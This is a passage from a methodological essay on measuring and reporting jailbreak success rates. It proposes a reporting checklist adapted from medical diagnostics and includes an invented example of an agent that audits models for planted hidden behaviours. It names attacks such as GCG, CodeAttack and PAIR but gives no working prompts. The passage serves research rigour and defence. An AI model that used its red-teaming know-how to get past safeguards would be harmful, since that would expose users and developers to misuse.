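The older method may also do badly because of details that people don't usually think of as settings. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B in five slightly different set-ups, all reasonable attempts to implement the attack, and the ASR ranged from 71% to 85%. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), it was 47%. In another experiment, on Llama 2 7B, mishandling a whitespace token cut GCG's success rate by 28%. The mistake is hard to notice because the token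 is often invisible in printed text.

Rebuilding an attack from its paper can weaken it too. When Fang and colleagues had AI agents rebuild five attacks, the average ASR was 66.5% from the paper's text alone and 86.3% when the agents could also read the original code. The published average was 77.0%. A competitor who worked from the text could therefore have unintentionally reported a baseline about ten points below the published average. The five included some of the attacks whose reruns had most exceeded their published rates, so having the code probably helps less on average.

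Researchers can reproduce a baseline attack faithfully and still choose which configuration to report. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal cite CodeAttack, which hides a request in computer code. Its published success rate on Claude 2 was 24% in Python and 74% in Go, and a later paper could give either figure as the rate for "CodeAttack".

These examples show that a baseline can easily come out too weak, but they don't establish how often this happens. A team can guard against it by searching as many settings for the older method as for its own, on the same development goals. It should also check that its version of the older method roughly reproduces the published rate before comparing the two methods.

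### What reruns show about lucky runs

If researchers usually published their luckiest run, reruns would score lower on average. The 30 attacks that Fang and colleagues reproduced allow a rough check:

| Reproduced rate compared with published rate | Attacks |
|---|---|
| More than 10 points lower | 2 |
| 5 to 10 points lower | 5 |
| Up to 5 points lower | 7 |
| The same | 2 |
| Up to 5 points higher | 9 |
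| 5 to 10 points higher | 1 |
| More than 10 points higher | 4 |

As many attacks beat their published success rates as fell short of them, and most of the largest differences were gains. Some of those gains came from better engineering. The attack that rose most, from 68% to 88%, had stronger retries in the new version. Second tries at attacks with large shortfalls also helped, cutting the average shortfall of six attacks from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without them, the average for all 30 attacks would have been about 1.5 points below the published rates. A gap that small makes a large, general habit of publishing lucky runs unlikely.

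The 15 attacks with published success rates above 90% scored 3.2 points lower on average when reproduced, while the other 15 scored 3.7 points higher. Noisy measurements produce this pattern even if nobody selects which results to report, because an unusually high score tends to include some good luck. A rate near 100% also has more room to fall than to rise.

However, this kind of rerun cannot detect most of the other selections, because it uses the published settings and goals. A setting that happened to suit those goals would suit them again, so detecting it requires testing on new goals.

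### Models left out of the paper

Fang and colleagues also ran all 30 attacks on the same ten models with one judge, and the results show how much a team could raise its reported success rate by leaving out models. The attack JAIL-CON-CIT succeeded on 100% of goals against Qwen3-14B and 94% against GPT-5.1, but 0% against GPT-OSS-120B. EquaCode's success rate ranged from 100% against GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2% against GPT-OSS-120B.

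Dropping a model can reverse a conclusion about which kind of attack works better. On GPT-4, attacks that refined their prompts using the target's replies had an average success rate of 71.5%, compared with 45.0% for attacks that generated many candidates and kept the best. On GPT-5.1, the refining attacks averaged 26.8% and the others 50.9%. An advocate of either approach could therefore support it by reporting only one of the two models.

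Nobody seems to have counted how often red-teaming researchers test a model and then leave it out of the paper. Readers can rarely tell, because most lists of target models look arbitrary. The simplest remedy is for papers to name every model the method was scored on, including in pilot tests, and give the success rate for each.

### Private tests on a leaderboard

The best-documented case of selective disclosure in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard of general ability, not from red teaming. People on the site compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers had tested many private versions of a model there and could choose to publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4.

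How much this raised the ratings is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but their paper gives the gain as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation between versions. LMArena, which runs the site, puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it vanishes as new votes arrive. (Neither side is disinterested, since several of the critics worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.)

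Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly replied that the difference was only noise because the confidence intervals overlapped, but a developer who publishes the better score still benefits from that noise. With the experiment's margins of error of about 21 points, the better of two identical copies would score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 a little over 20. More votes shrink both the margins and this gain, which may explain much of the disagreement.

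When the versions actually differ in quality, part of the gain from picking the best one is real. Two versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, and LMArena argues that helping developers find their better model is good. It is also good for a red team to search for a better attack, as long as it doesn't report the score from the search as its final result.

Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several private versions and see the results privately. But if a tested model is later released, its score remains preliminary until the site has collected enough new votes. Like held-out goals, those votes correct the winner's score, but readers still don't learn how many versions lost. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score and suggested a limit of three private versions at a time.

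### Studies that nobody publishes

No study seems to have measured publication bias in red teaming directly. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) provides the nearest evidence, a small pilot that scored ten alignment papers, three of them on red teaming or safety evaluation. Only one of the ten met the standard for complete reporting. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim. One person did all the scoring, and with only ten papers, the true share that cite such independent checks could be as high as 28%. The pilot covers only published papers, so it can't be used to estimate how many failed attacks never became papers.

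Medical researchers can estimate how many studies go unpublished because some of them register their studies in a public database. *Publication and reporting of test accuracy studies registered in ClinicalTrials.gov* (Korevaar, Ochodo and colleagues, 2014) followed 418 registered studies of diagnostic tests. At least 18 months after the studies were due to finish, researchers had published only 54% of them. Of 153 published studies registered before completion, 32% differed from their registration, most often in the outcomes they reported.

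There is some evidence that a study's results affect its publication, though unpublished studies don't necessarily have bad results. In *Time to publication among completed diagnostic accuracy studies*, Korevaar, van Es and colleagues (2016) found a median time to publication of 22 months for studies with an above-median Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) and 27 months for the rest. The delay arose before submission, which took 11 months for the better results and 17 for the worse. Journals then took about equally long with both. Researchers therefore seem to have been slower to write up disappointing results, and some may never have written them up.

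Without a register, people sometimes look for missing studies with a *funnel plot*, a graph of each study's result against its size. Small studies' results vary more than large ones', but they should scatter evenly in both directions. If small studies with poor results are missing, the plot is lopsided. *The performance of tests of publication bias and other sample size effects* (2005) simulated how well statistical tests detect this in studies of diagnostic accuracy. The standard tests gave too many false positives. A version using the "effective sample size", which accounts for unequal numbers of sick and healthy people, was valid. But every test had low power when true accuracy varied between studies, so a symmetrical plot was little reassurance that no studies were missing.

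A funnel plot of jailbreak papers would probably be even less informative. Their success rates vary with the target model, the judge and the number of attempts, and that variation would hide any gap left by missing studies. A register would be more useful, but making one available is not enough. In medicine, only about one in 22 test accuracy studies in higher-impact journals had registered its main outcomes before completion, according to *Infrequent and incomplete registration of test accuracy studies* (2014).

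### An open search and a fixed test

*Preregistration* means recording a study's plan, with a date, before starting the study. Red-teamers reasonably object that their work is exploratory. A tester who notices that a model becomes careless after a long technical discussion should pursue that, even though the team couldn't have planned for it. A team doesn't need to preregister if it claims only that the model can fail.

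A team that wants to make a claim about how often its method works, or whether it beats another, can still explore freely if it divides the work into two phases. In the first, it tries whatever it likes on a set of development goals and models. Before the second, it fixes and registers the method, the number of attempts, the judge, the baselines and their settings, the target models, the main comparison and the rules for excluding a result. It then runs the test once on goals it has not used before and publishes every result. If the test suggests a further improvement, the team can report it as a new idea that still needs its own test.

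An attack can still adapt when its method is fixed in advance. For an automated attack, the team fixes the program that selects what to try next, but not the prompts it will write. For human testers, the team can fix their number, experience, hours and goals, and let them say what they like to the model.

Splitting the goals makes the test somewhat less precise. A team with 150 goals might use 50 for the search and 100 for the test. At a success rate of 50%, the test's margin of error would be about ten points, instead of about eight with all 150. This loss is small compared with the 13 points that the best of 20 settings can gain by luck.

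Preregistration is easier to get around in AI than in medicine because experiments are so cheap that a team can run the whole test privately, see that it works and then register it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) addresses this by testing on models released after registration. Its researchers tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models, then registered their protocol and a rule for which future models would count. They ran the main test on the first eligible release, Grok 4.20, and used five later models to check whether the result persisted. A red team could do the same with a jailbreak. If the jailbreak's success rate fell, though, the team wouldn't know whether the old rate had been inflated or the new model was better defended. Testing held-out goals on the old models as well would help to distinguish these explanations.

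Exploratory data also have to stay separate from the data used to test the resulting hypotheses. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), exploratory tests with 50 cases per condition shaped the hypotheses of a preregistered second phase, but all 600 items remained in the main dataset. The paper acknowledges that this makes the second phase less of a new prediction. It handled its engineering pilot better, using about 5% of the cases only to check that the software worked and discarding them before the analysis.

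Teams that don't preregister can still keep a full log, and those that do should keep one for the search phase. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) includes a template for reporting how many prompt versions researchers explored, which models they tried during development, and whether early results influenced the hypotheses. From this, a reader can estimate how much of a reported rate might be luck. If the settings were fixed in advance, the best result from 20 settings tested on the same 50 goals may overstate the success rate by up to 13 percentage points, compared with at most four on 500 goals.

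A team cannot log every informal conversation with a model, but it can start logging when it first scores responses against a set of goals, and report the hours it spent on earlier work. The log should include the settings, the model version and the result on every goal for each configuration, including those the team abandoned. Software can record most of this automatically. A log cannot prove that the team did no unrecorded work, so it is weaker evidence than a test on new models or goals.

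Some logs contain working jailbreaks, so publishing them would also help attackers. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure: full publication, publication with dangerous details removed, access for vetted researchers, and delayed release. A team that withholds material would say what kind it is, why it is dangerous and when they will reconsider. In most cases the list of settings, the number of attempts and the success rates can be public even if the prompts cannot. Navaie would also vary the requirements with the type of claim. Exploratory work would need little more than a clear label, while empirical claims meant to guide research would need a preregistration or analysis plan and a report of all results, including failures.

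## A reporting checklist for red-teaming methods

Most of the facts that readers need to interpret a success rate fit in a sentence or two, but papers often leave them out. Kaur reviewed nine public documents in which AI developers reported safety results, and found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. Even exact counts can be ambiguous. Anthropic reported in its model card for Claude 2 that the model gave a harmful response to four of 328 prompts. But Anthropic had collected five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not say how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which matters more to users than the share of prompts.

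Studies of diagnostic tests had similar gaps, and medical researchers responded by agreeing on a list of what every study should report.

### What STARD requires

A group of researchers and journal editors published the first STARD statement in two dozen journals in 2003. They chose items that would help readers judge whether a study was biased, its findings applied elsewhere and its conclusions were sound. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) describes how a larger group of 85 people revised the list. Members proposed and endorsed changes in a two-round online survey, a steering committee agreed on a draft over two days in Amsterdam, and researchers, peer reviewers and editors then tried it out.

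The revised list has 30 items and fits on one page. Authors have to explain what the test is for and how they found their participants, including whether they took every eligible person in sequence, a random sample or whoever was convenient. They describe the index test and the reference standard in enough detail for others to repeat them, and say whether the people reading each test knew the result of the other. They report how they handled missing and unclear results. A diagram shows how many people entered the study, how many dropped out at each stage and why, and a table compares the index test's results with those of the reference standard. The 2015 revision added items on hypotheses, sample size, registration, the study protocol and funding, partly to discourage selective reporting and overly generous interpretation.

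*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extended the list to tests that use AI, such as software that reads scans. More than 240 people took part in a Delphi process, in which experts answer repeated rounds of questions until they largely agree. STARD-AI has 40 items, of which 18 are new or modified. Authors must say where their data came from, who labelled it, how they divided it between training and testing, and whether it resembles the population on which doctors will use the test. They must also say whether the system's outputs are stored and open to audit.

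STARD-AI covers studies that use an AI system to test patients, so it does not apply to red teaming, which tests the AI system itself.

#### Why a complete report can describe a bad study

A reporting guideline covers what authors disclose, not how well they did the work. The EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting checklist* has one column, where authors enter where each item appears in the paper or why they left it out, and no column for marks. A team that tested an audit on the same models it had used to develop the audit could complete every item by disclosing this, but its success rate would still be too high. Medicine has a separate tool, QUADAS-3, for judging the study itself.

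A total score would also treat all omissions alike, although a missing funding statement rarely matters as much as a missing table of results. Researchers count reported items to see how completely a field reports its studies, but the count is not a grade for any one study.

### Whether STARD improved reporting

Reporting has improved only slightly since STARD appeared. Bossuyt and colleagues cite evaluations that found a mean gain of 1.4 items per study after the 2003 version (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.2). *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory* compared 66 studies from 2015 and 2019 to see whether making STARD compulsory had helped. The median rose from 18.0 to 19.5 items out of 29, so the typical 2019 study still left out about a third of the list. The estimated difference between the two years was 2.2 items (1.2 to 3.3).

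*Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* found a slight overall improvement in the journal *European Radiology* over the same period, with larger gains on particular items:

| Item | 2015 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Methods for estimating or comparing accuracy | 28.6% | 59.7% |
| Flow diagram | 21.4% | 50.0% |
| Table of test results against the reference standard | 9.5% | 19.4% |
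| Where to find the full protocol | 9.5% | 29.2% |

In 2019, fewer than one in five studies included the required table of results, although readers need the counts in it to check the reported accuracy. Authors also described the index test better than the reference standard. Red-teaming papers could easily do the same by spending pages on the attack and only a few lines on the judge.

Other fields give less reason for optimism. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* examined 74 studies of bedside ultrasound. The studies reported 19.7 of STARD's 30 items on average, and only five mentioned following STARD. *The quality of reporting of primary test accuracy studies* found that about 65% of gynaecology papers identified themselves as diagnostic accuracy studies, both before and after STARD. But only 17 of the gynaecology papers came from the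 later period, so the true change could be as large as 25 percentage points in either direction.

All of these studies are snapshots or comparisons over time, and none has a control group of journals that ignored STARD, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. The evidence supports a modest benefit at best, and it suggests that publishing a list achieves little unless somebody checks that authors have followed it.

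### The checklist

Nobody seems to have adapted STARD to red teaming before. The closest attempt is probably the supplement to *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a study of language models that support clinical decisions. The supplement uses parts of STARD-AI and treats an AI judge as the index test, with a second judge and blinded clinicians as the reference standard. Gringras proposes a checklist, VERSIO-AI, for papers that test the capabilities of off-the-shelf models, because STARD-AI and similar guidelines don't cover such papers.

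The following list adapts STARD's approach to attacks and audits:

| Item | What to report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The claim | Whether the result should show that a model can fail, that one method beats another, or that the method tells flawed models from sound ones; the attacker's assumed access; the method's intended use | Each of these claims needs different evidence. |
| 2. Targets and sound controls | The rule for choosing models, exact versions and test dates, and how the team knows which models are flawed and which are sound | An easy set of models can make a weak method look strong. |
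| 3. Goals and exclusions | The list of goals and where it came from, and every goal or model dropped, with the reason and whether results were already known | Dropping hard goals raises the success rate without improving the method. |
| 4. Attempts, stopping rule and cost | The most responses allowed per goal, the average used, what ends a run, calls to other models, money and staff time | Most methods succeed more often when they get more tries. |
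| 5. The judge | The written definition of success, the judge's version and instructions, and its error rates for each target model and each method | Different error rates can reverse the ranking of two methods. |
| 6. Clean results checked | How many results reported as clean people checked, how they chose them, and how many failures they found | Nobody can estimate the missed failures without this. |
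| 7. Settings tried | Every version of the method scored during development, and whether the final goals and models were new | The best score from many settings is partly luck. |
| 8. Unmodified-request baseline | The success rate of the plain request with the same model settings and number of tries; for an audit, the result with ordinary chat alone | Some successes would have happened without the method. |
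| 9. Full counts with intervals | Successes and totals for each model, the unit counted, and 95% confidence intervals | Readers can then recalculate the rate for the cases that concern them. |
| 10. Failed runs | Crashes, time-outs, unreadable outputs and retries, and how the team counted them | Discarding or repeating awkward runs can move the rate either way. |
| 11. Details withheld | What kind of material is missing, why, who outside the team has seen it, and when the team will reconsider | Readers otherwise can't tell a safety precaution from a concealed result. |

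STARD's items on registration, the protocol and funding can be used unchanged. Teams should also say whether they have kept the models' responses for others to audit, as in STARD-AI.

The checklist is most useful before the experiment starts, because some of these facts can't be recovered afterwards. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments for their reanalysis because earlier researchers hadn't logged enough detail. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* lists the records that a study should keep, but says that its own study lacks some of them, including saved histories of the attempts on each request.

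### What existing proposals already cover

Most of these items appear in at least one earlier proposal. Chouldechova and colleagues make recommendations about the claim, the choice of requests and the judge's error rates, and item 8 comes from their plain resampling baseline.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* has the most detailed list for attacks. It covers the text of every goal, the order of prompts and responses, failed calls, retries, and the decisions that ended each search. It also distinguishes repeating the whole experiment from collecting many responses within one run, which doesn't measure how much the result would vary between runs.

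Kaur's 22-field template is for reporting clean results. It includes the unit of a trial, exact counts, a confidence bound, and the rates at which the procedure elicits harm from unsafe and acceptable models. It has no field for the judge, so a team could complete it without reporting how often its judge missed a harmful response.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society to write *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for the reports that AI developers publish with new models. Its 28 criteria cover the threat, the construction and marking of the test, how testers drew out the model's abilities, the results, the comparison with people, and the interpretation. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum level and one point for meeting its full level. The points measure disclosure and do not show whether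 the model is safe.

STREAM covers tests with a fixed set of questions about chemical and biological dangers. McCaslin and colleagues say that this version is not sufficient for red teaming. For instance, its baseline is usually human expert performance, which helps show whether a model's knowledge is dangerous but not whether a jailbreak adds anything to a plain request. Some of its criteria would still improve red-teaming papers. One requires developers to say which scores would change their conclusion and whether they decided this before the test. Another covers any notable disagreement over what the results mean.

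Navaie proposes broader norms for AI safety research, in which a reviewer scores a paper from 0 to 2 on each of eight principles. In a trial on eight well-known papers, the two on red teaming and safety evaluation averaged 1.5 for adversarial testing and 0 for both full reporting and independent verification. Two coders agreed well on the papers they both scored, but there were only three of these, so the trial shows little more than that people can apply the scores.

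This table compares the proposals with the checklist. "Part" means a proposal covers some of an item, or covers it only in general terms.

| Item | Chouldechova and colleagues | *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* | Kaur | McCaslin and colleagues | Navaie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Targets and sound controls | No | Part | Part | Part | No |
| 3. Goals and exclusions | Part | Yes | Part | Yes | No |
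| 4. Attempts, stopping rule and cost | Part | Yes | Part | Part | Part |
| 5. Judge and error rates | Yes | Part | No | Part | Part |
| 6. Clean results checked | No | Part | No | No | No |
| 7. Settings tried | No | Part | No | Part | Part |
| 8. Unmodified-request baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Part |
| 9. Full counts with intervals | No | Part | Yes | Part | Part |
| 10. Failed runs | No | Yes | No | Part | Part |
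| 11. Details withheld | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Item 6 has the weakest coverage. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends that human labels include a sample of all responses, which would reveal some of the judge's misses, but none of the five requires papers to report how many clean results people checked. None has a rule for choosing target models either, so that part of item 2 comes from STARD's requirements for choosing patients. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal make the fullest proposal for item 7, which is to report the success rate for every setting. They note that some jailbreak papers already report how results vary with a few settings, but mainly to explain the researchers' choice of setting.

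Standards bodies have focused on how organisations manage AI. Navaie compares the eight principles with the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. All three have provisions on testing or documentation, but Navaie concludes that an organisation could comply with all of them and still produce research that scores badly. For example, neither the US framework nor the ISO standard requires researchers to register an analysis plan.

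### A specimen

Suppose a team has built an AI agent that audits models for hidden behaviours. All the details here are invented. STARD would require a flow diagram, which in words might read:

1. The team considers 60 models, 32 with a planted flaw and 28 without.
2. It excludes 12 before the audit begins. In five, the planted flaw is too weak to appear reliably. Three are near-copies of a model used to develop the agent. Two are too damaged by training to hold a conversation, and two of the supposedly sound models turn out to have a flaw of their own.
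3. The agent audits the remaining 48 models, 24 flawed and 24 sound.
4. It flags 18 of the flawed models and misses six.
5. It flags three of the sound models and passes 21.
6. Every model that enters the audit appears in the results.

The rest of the report could be this short:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Claim | The agent distinguishes models with a planted hidden behaviour from models without one. Its intended use is to select models for closer inspection. The study makes no claim about flaws that arise naturally. |
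| 2. Targets and sound controls | Twelve flaws are obvious in ordinary chat and 12 are subtle. Twelve sound models had harmless extra training, and 12 have a conspicuous but innocent habit. An appendix lists versions and dates. |
| 3. Goals and exclusions | Each flawed model has one of 12 behaviours from a list fixed in advance. The flow diagram gives the exclusions. |
| 4. Attempts, stopping rule and cost | Each model gets one audit, which ends when the agent submits its report or has sent 200 messages. An audit costs about $30. |
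| 5. Judge | A judge model flags a target if the agent's report alleges a specific hidden behaviour. Two people who did not know which models were flawed read all 48 reports and agreed with every verdict. |
| 6. Clean results checked | All 27. The team knows from training and earlier tests which of them have a planted flaw. |
| 7. Settings tried | Nine sets of instructions, scored on 12 other models. The team fixed the final set before the test. |
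| 8. Baseline | With ordinary chat alone and the same message limit, the agent flags 12 flawed models and three sound ones. |
| 9. Counts and intervals | Sensitivity is 18/24, or 75% (95% interval 55% to 88%). Specificity is 21/24, or 87.5% (69% to 96%). |
| 10. Failed runs | Two audits of sound models crashed. The team reran each once, under a rule set in advance, and the agent flagged neither. |
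| 11. Details withheld | The training data for two behaviours that involve weapons. A named outside researcher has read it and confirmed the results for those models. |

(The intervals use Wilson's method, which suits small samples. The exact method gives slightly wider ones, 53% to 90% and 68% to 97%.)

A reader can calculate from these entries that the agent's sensitivity would have been 18/29, or 62%, if the team had kept the five models with weak flaws and the agent had missed them all. The agent flags 75% of flawed models and 12.5% of sound ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that a model is flawed by six. If only 2% of the models in use were flawed, about 11% of the flags would be right.

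Counts for each group would give more information. Suppose the agent finds 11 of the 12 obvious flaws and seven of the 12 subtle ones, and all three false alarms are on the harder controls, the models with innocent habits. Sensitivity is then 58% for subtle flaws, and specificity is 75% for the harder controls. The team should also say whether each behaviour the agent alleges is the planted one. If the agent named the wrong behaviour in two of its 18 correct flags, it identified only 16 of the 24 flaws, or 67%.

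### Objections to a checklist

#### The cost to small teams

A long checklist could favour large companies, which have staff to fill in forms. McCaslin and colleagues tried to avoid this by asking mainly about work that a careful evaluator would do anyway. They wrote sample answers for their criteria and found that many took only a few sentences. Most of the red-teaming items also require little extra work, since a team already knows how many settings it tried and can have its software record every failed run.

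Measuring the judge's error rates takes a lot of time. With four target models, three methods and 100 human labels for each combination, a team needs 1,200 labels. At three minutes each, that is 60 hours of reading. A small team could check only the models and methods in its main comparison and say that it did not measure the rest. STARD's form allows this by letting authors give a reason for leaving an item out. Using sound models as controls can also take a lot of work, but a paper needs them only if it claims to tell flawed models from sound ones.

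Navaie points out that a laboratory that adopts strict norms alone is at a disadvantage to its competitors. If conferences or funders required the same items from everyone, this disadvantage would largely disappear.

#### Hazardous detail

Under STREAM, a developer can leave out hazardous material without losing points if it gives the material to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and the published report includes a statement from that party. McCaslin and colleagues also show how to black out the dangerous parts of a sample question while leaving enough to show how difficult the question is.

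Navaie adds a procedure for deciding what to withhold. A committee records who could misuse the material, how likely and serious the harm would be, and whether redaction would prevent it. The committee includes the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert, and its members sign a public entry that describes the restriction without revealing the content. Anyone can challenge the decision before a second committee, at least half of whose members must be new.

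A two-person team may find it hard to assemble a committee or get a government institute's attention. For most jailbreak papers, it would probably be enough for one named outside researcher to see the withheld prompts and count the successes again. Occasionally, the results for each setting could show an attacker which version works best. The team can then publish only the number of settings and the range of success rates.

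#### Box-ticking

Authors can fill in a checklist without improving their study or even reporting it properly. In one filled-in copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, from a study that analysed acoustic features, the authors gave a location for most items but left nine entries blank, including the intended sample size, registration, the protocol, funding, commercial interests, and the availability of data and code. An editor can at least see from the blanks what to ask for.

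Vague questions make box-ticking easier, so McCaslin and colleagues replaced questions such as whether a report describes how developers built the test with narrower ones, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. Asking for numbers is even better. A team can write "we validated the judge" after reading five responses, but if it has to report the number of responses and the errors it found, readers will see how weak the check was. The numbers in a flow diagram also have to add up, so leaving out a group of models usually creates a visible gap unless the team deliberately hides it.

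Someone has to look at the underlying records to catch deliberate concealment. Navaie suggests that conferences and funders audit a random selection of papers and choose some important claims by lottery for independent testing. Nobody has yet shown that these measures work for AI safety research, and Navaie describes the whole code as a proposal that still needs validation. STARD's record suggests that a form nobody checks would help only modestly.

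### A minimum for a short paper

A workshop paper or blog post may have no room for 11 items. If it claims only that a model can fail, it needs just enough detail for other people to reproduce the failure. A paper that reports a success rate for an attack should include at least six facts in the main text:

- the claim and the definition of success
- the number of tries per goal and what ended them
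- who or what judged the responses, and how many people checked
- the result of sending the plain request equally often
- the counts for every model tested, with intervals
- the number of settings tried, and whether the final goals were new

A short paper on an audit should report the results on sound models instead of the plain-request baseline, along with how many of the clean results someone checked. The remaining details can go in an appendix or a public file.

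All six facts fit in one paragraph. Here is an invented example:

> This study compares the attack with plain requests on two models. A success is a response that gives specific, usable help with the request. We sampled up to 20 responses per goal from the attack and stopped at the first success. The attack achieved 41 of 80 goals on Model A (51%, 95% interval 40% to 62%) and 12 of 80 on Model B (15%, 9% to 24%). The plain request, sent up to 20 times per goal, achieved 22 on Model A and 3 on Model B. An AI judge screened the responses. Two people who did not know the method then read every response the judge accepted, and the counts exclude those they rejected. They also read 100 responses the judge had rejected and found one success. We chose the settings from 12 candidates, using 40 other goals, and tested no other models.

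The attack therefore added 19 goals to what plain requests achieved on Model A, and nine on Model B.

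## Judging a published result

Readers also have to judge the study behind the report. In medicine, people who gather all the studies of a diagnostic test can use a tool called QUADAS to decide how far to trust each one. *QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026) introduced the current version, most of which carries over to red teaming.

### The six phases

The University of Bristol's guide to the tool sets out six phases and how often a reviewer goes through each:

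| Phase | How often | Equivalent for a red-teaming result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the question | Once per review | Write down what you want to know |
| 2. Define the ideal trial | Once per review, for each question | Describe the study that would answer the question best |
| 3. Draw a flow diagram | Once per study | Trace the models, goals and runs from selection to the final count |
| 4. Choose the estimates to assess | Once per study | Pick the figures that bear on the question |
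| 5. Assess risk of bias and applicability | For each estimate | Compare each figure's origins with the ideal study |
| 6. Make an overall judgement | For each estimate | Decide how much weight the figure can bear |

Suppose a reader wants to know whether attack A achieves more harmful requests than attack B on current commercial models, for an attacker limited to 50 responses per request. In the ideal study, the team would draw several hundred requests at random from a defined range and fix the settings of both attacks in advance. It would run both attacks on every current commercial model, collecting 50 responses per request from each attack. Experts would read every response without knowing which attack had produced it.

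Nobody is likely to run this study, because of the cost and the providers' terms of service. But describing it helps a reader with a vague suspicion about a real paper list the specific differences between the two and ask how each could affect the result.

### Bias and applicability

*Risk of bias* is the risk that something about a study pushed its estimate away from the value it was meant to measure. *Applicability* is whether that value is the one the reader needs. A careful study of Llama 2 with blinded human judges would have a low risk of bias, but its success rate would be a poor guide to a current frontier model. A study of the frontier model the reader cares about would be more applicable, but it would have a high risk of bias if it relied on keyword matching.

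QUADAS-3 divides the assessment into four domains: participants, index test, target condition and analysis. Reviewers rate all four for risk of bias and the first three also for applicability, using "signalling questions" about specific faults.

A medical review from October 2026, *Diagnostic Accuracy of VE1 Immunohistochemistry for BRAF p.V600E in Colorectal Carcinoma*, shows how far the two kinds of rating can diverge. It assessed 28 estimates of how well an antibody stain detects a particular mutation in bowel tumours:

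| Domain | High risk of bias | Low risk of bias | Not enough information | High concern about applicability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 20 | 6 | 2 | 20 |
| Index test | 13 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Target condition | 16 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Analysis | 11 | 14 | 3 | Not rated |

For 16 of the 28 estimates, the reviewers saw a high risk of bias in how the studies had established which tumours carried the mutation, though they had no serious doubt that the studies were looking for the right one. Recurring faults included selecting patients by their genes, choosing cut-offs after seeing the results, doing genetic checks on only some tumours, and leaving out unclear results. Red teams make similar mistakes when they choose vulnerable models, pick the best setting after seeing the results, check only flagged transcripts, or drop failed runs.

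A high rating means the study's design leaves room for a substantial error, whether or not anyone has found one. The column for missing information matters because a reviewer who cannot tell how a study chose its patients should not record that it chose them badly.

#### Why each estimate gets its own rating

In QUADAS-2, the previous version, reviewers rated whole studies. Rating each estimate makes more sense when some of a paper's estimates are more reliable than others. In the MLCommons benchmark, for instance, Maple and colleagues used one of their target models to develop attacks. That is a reason to distrust the result for that model and, to a lesser extent, the average, but not the results for the other seven models.

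Different kinds of claim in the same paper need separate judgments. If a paper includes one reproducible jailbreak and a success rate from a judge whose accuracy was not checked, the jailbreak still proves that the model can fail. A single grade for the paper would either discredit the jailbreak or make the success rate seem better supported than it is.

### The domains as questions for red teaming

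| Domain | Red-teaming equivalent | Questions about bias | Question about applicability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Target models and goals | Did the team choose them by a stated rule? Did it drop any after seeing results? Had it developed the method on them? | Do they resemble the models and requests that concern the reader? |
| Index test | The red-teaming method | Did the team fix the settings and the number of tries before the test? Did the search use the final judge? | Would a real attacker or auditor have the same access, budget and skill? |
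| Target condition | The definition of success and the judge | How often is the judge wrong on each model and method? Did people check its verdicts without seeing them? | Does the definition match the harm that concerns the reader? |
| Analysis | The counts | Does every model, goal and run appear in the total? Does the interval treat repeated attempts as separate cases? Did anyone check the clean results? | Not rated |

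For an audit, the participants are the target models alone, and the target condition is the hidden flaw.

When comparing two methods that each have a good rating, the reader should also check that both attempted the same goals on the same models, or that the team assigned goals to the methods at random.

### A critic's own study

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of Qualcomm, argue in *The Great Pretender* that published success rates are "systematically inflated". If they are right, readers should discount the success rates in nearly every jailbreak paper, but their study deserves the same scrutiny as the papers it criticises.

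The study tested four attacks (Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo) on five open-weight models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Two sizes of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, served as judges. The main results cover 11 combinations of attack, model and judge.

The study concerns randomness. An attack may find different prompts each time it runs, and a judge may give different verdicts on the same response. The judge's *temperature* controls how random its verdicts are. At zero, it always picks its most probable verdict, while at higher settings it sometimes picks another.

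Monteuuis and colleagues propose a stricter definition of success, "consistency for attack success". The judge gives *k* verdicts, each scored 1 for harmful and 0 for safe, and the result is their product:

CAS = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₖ

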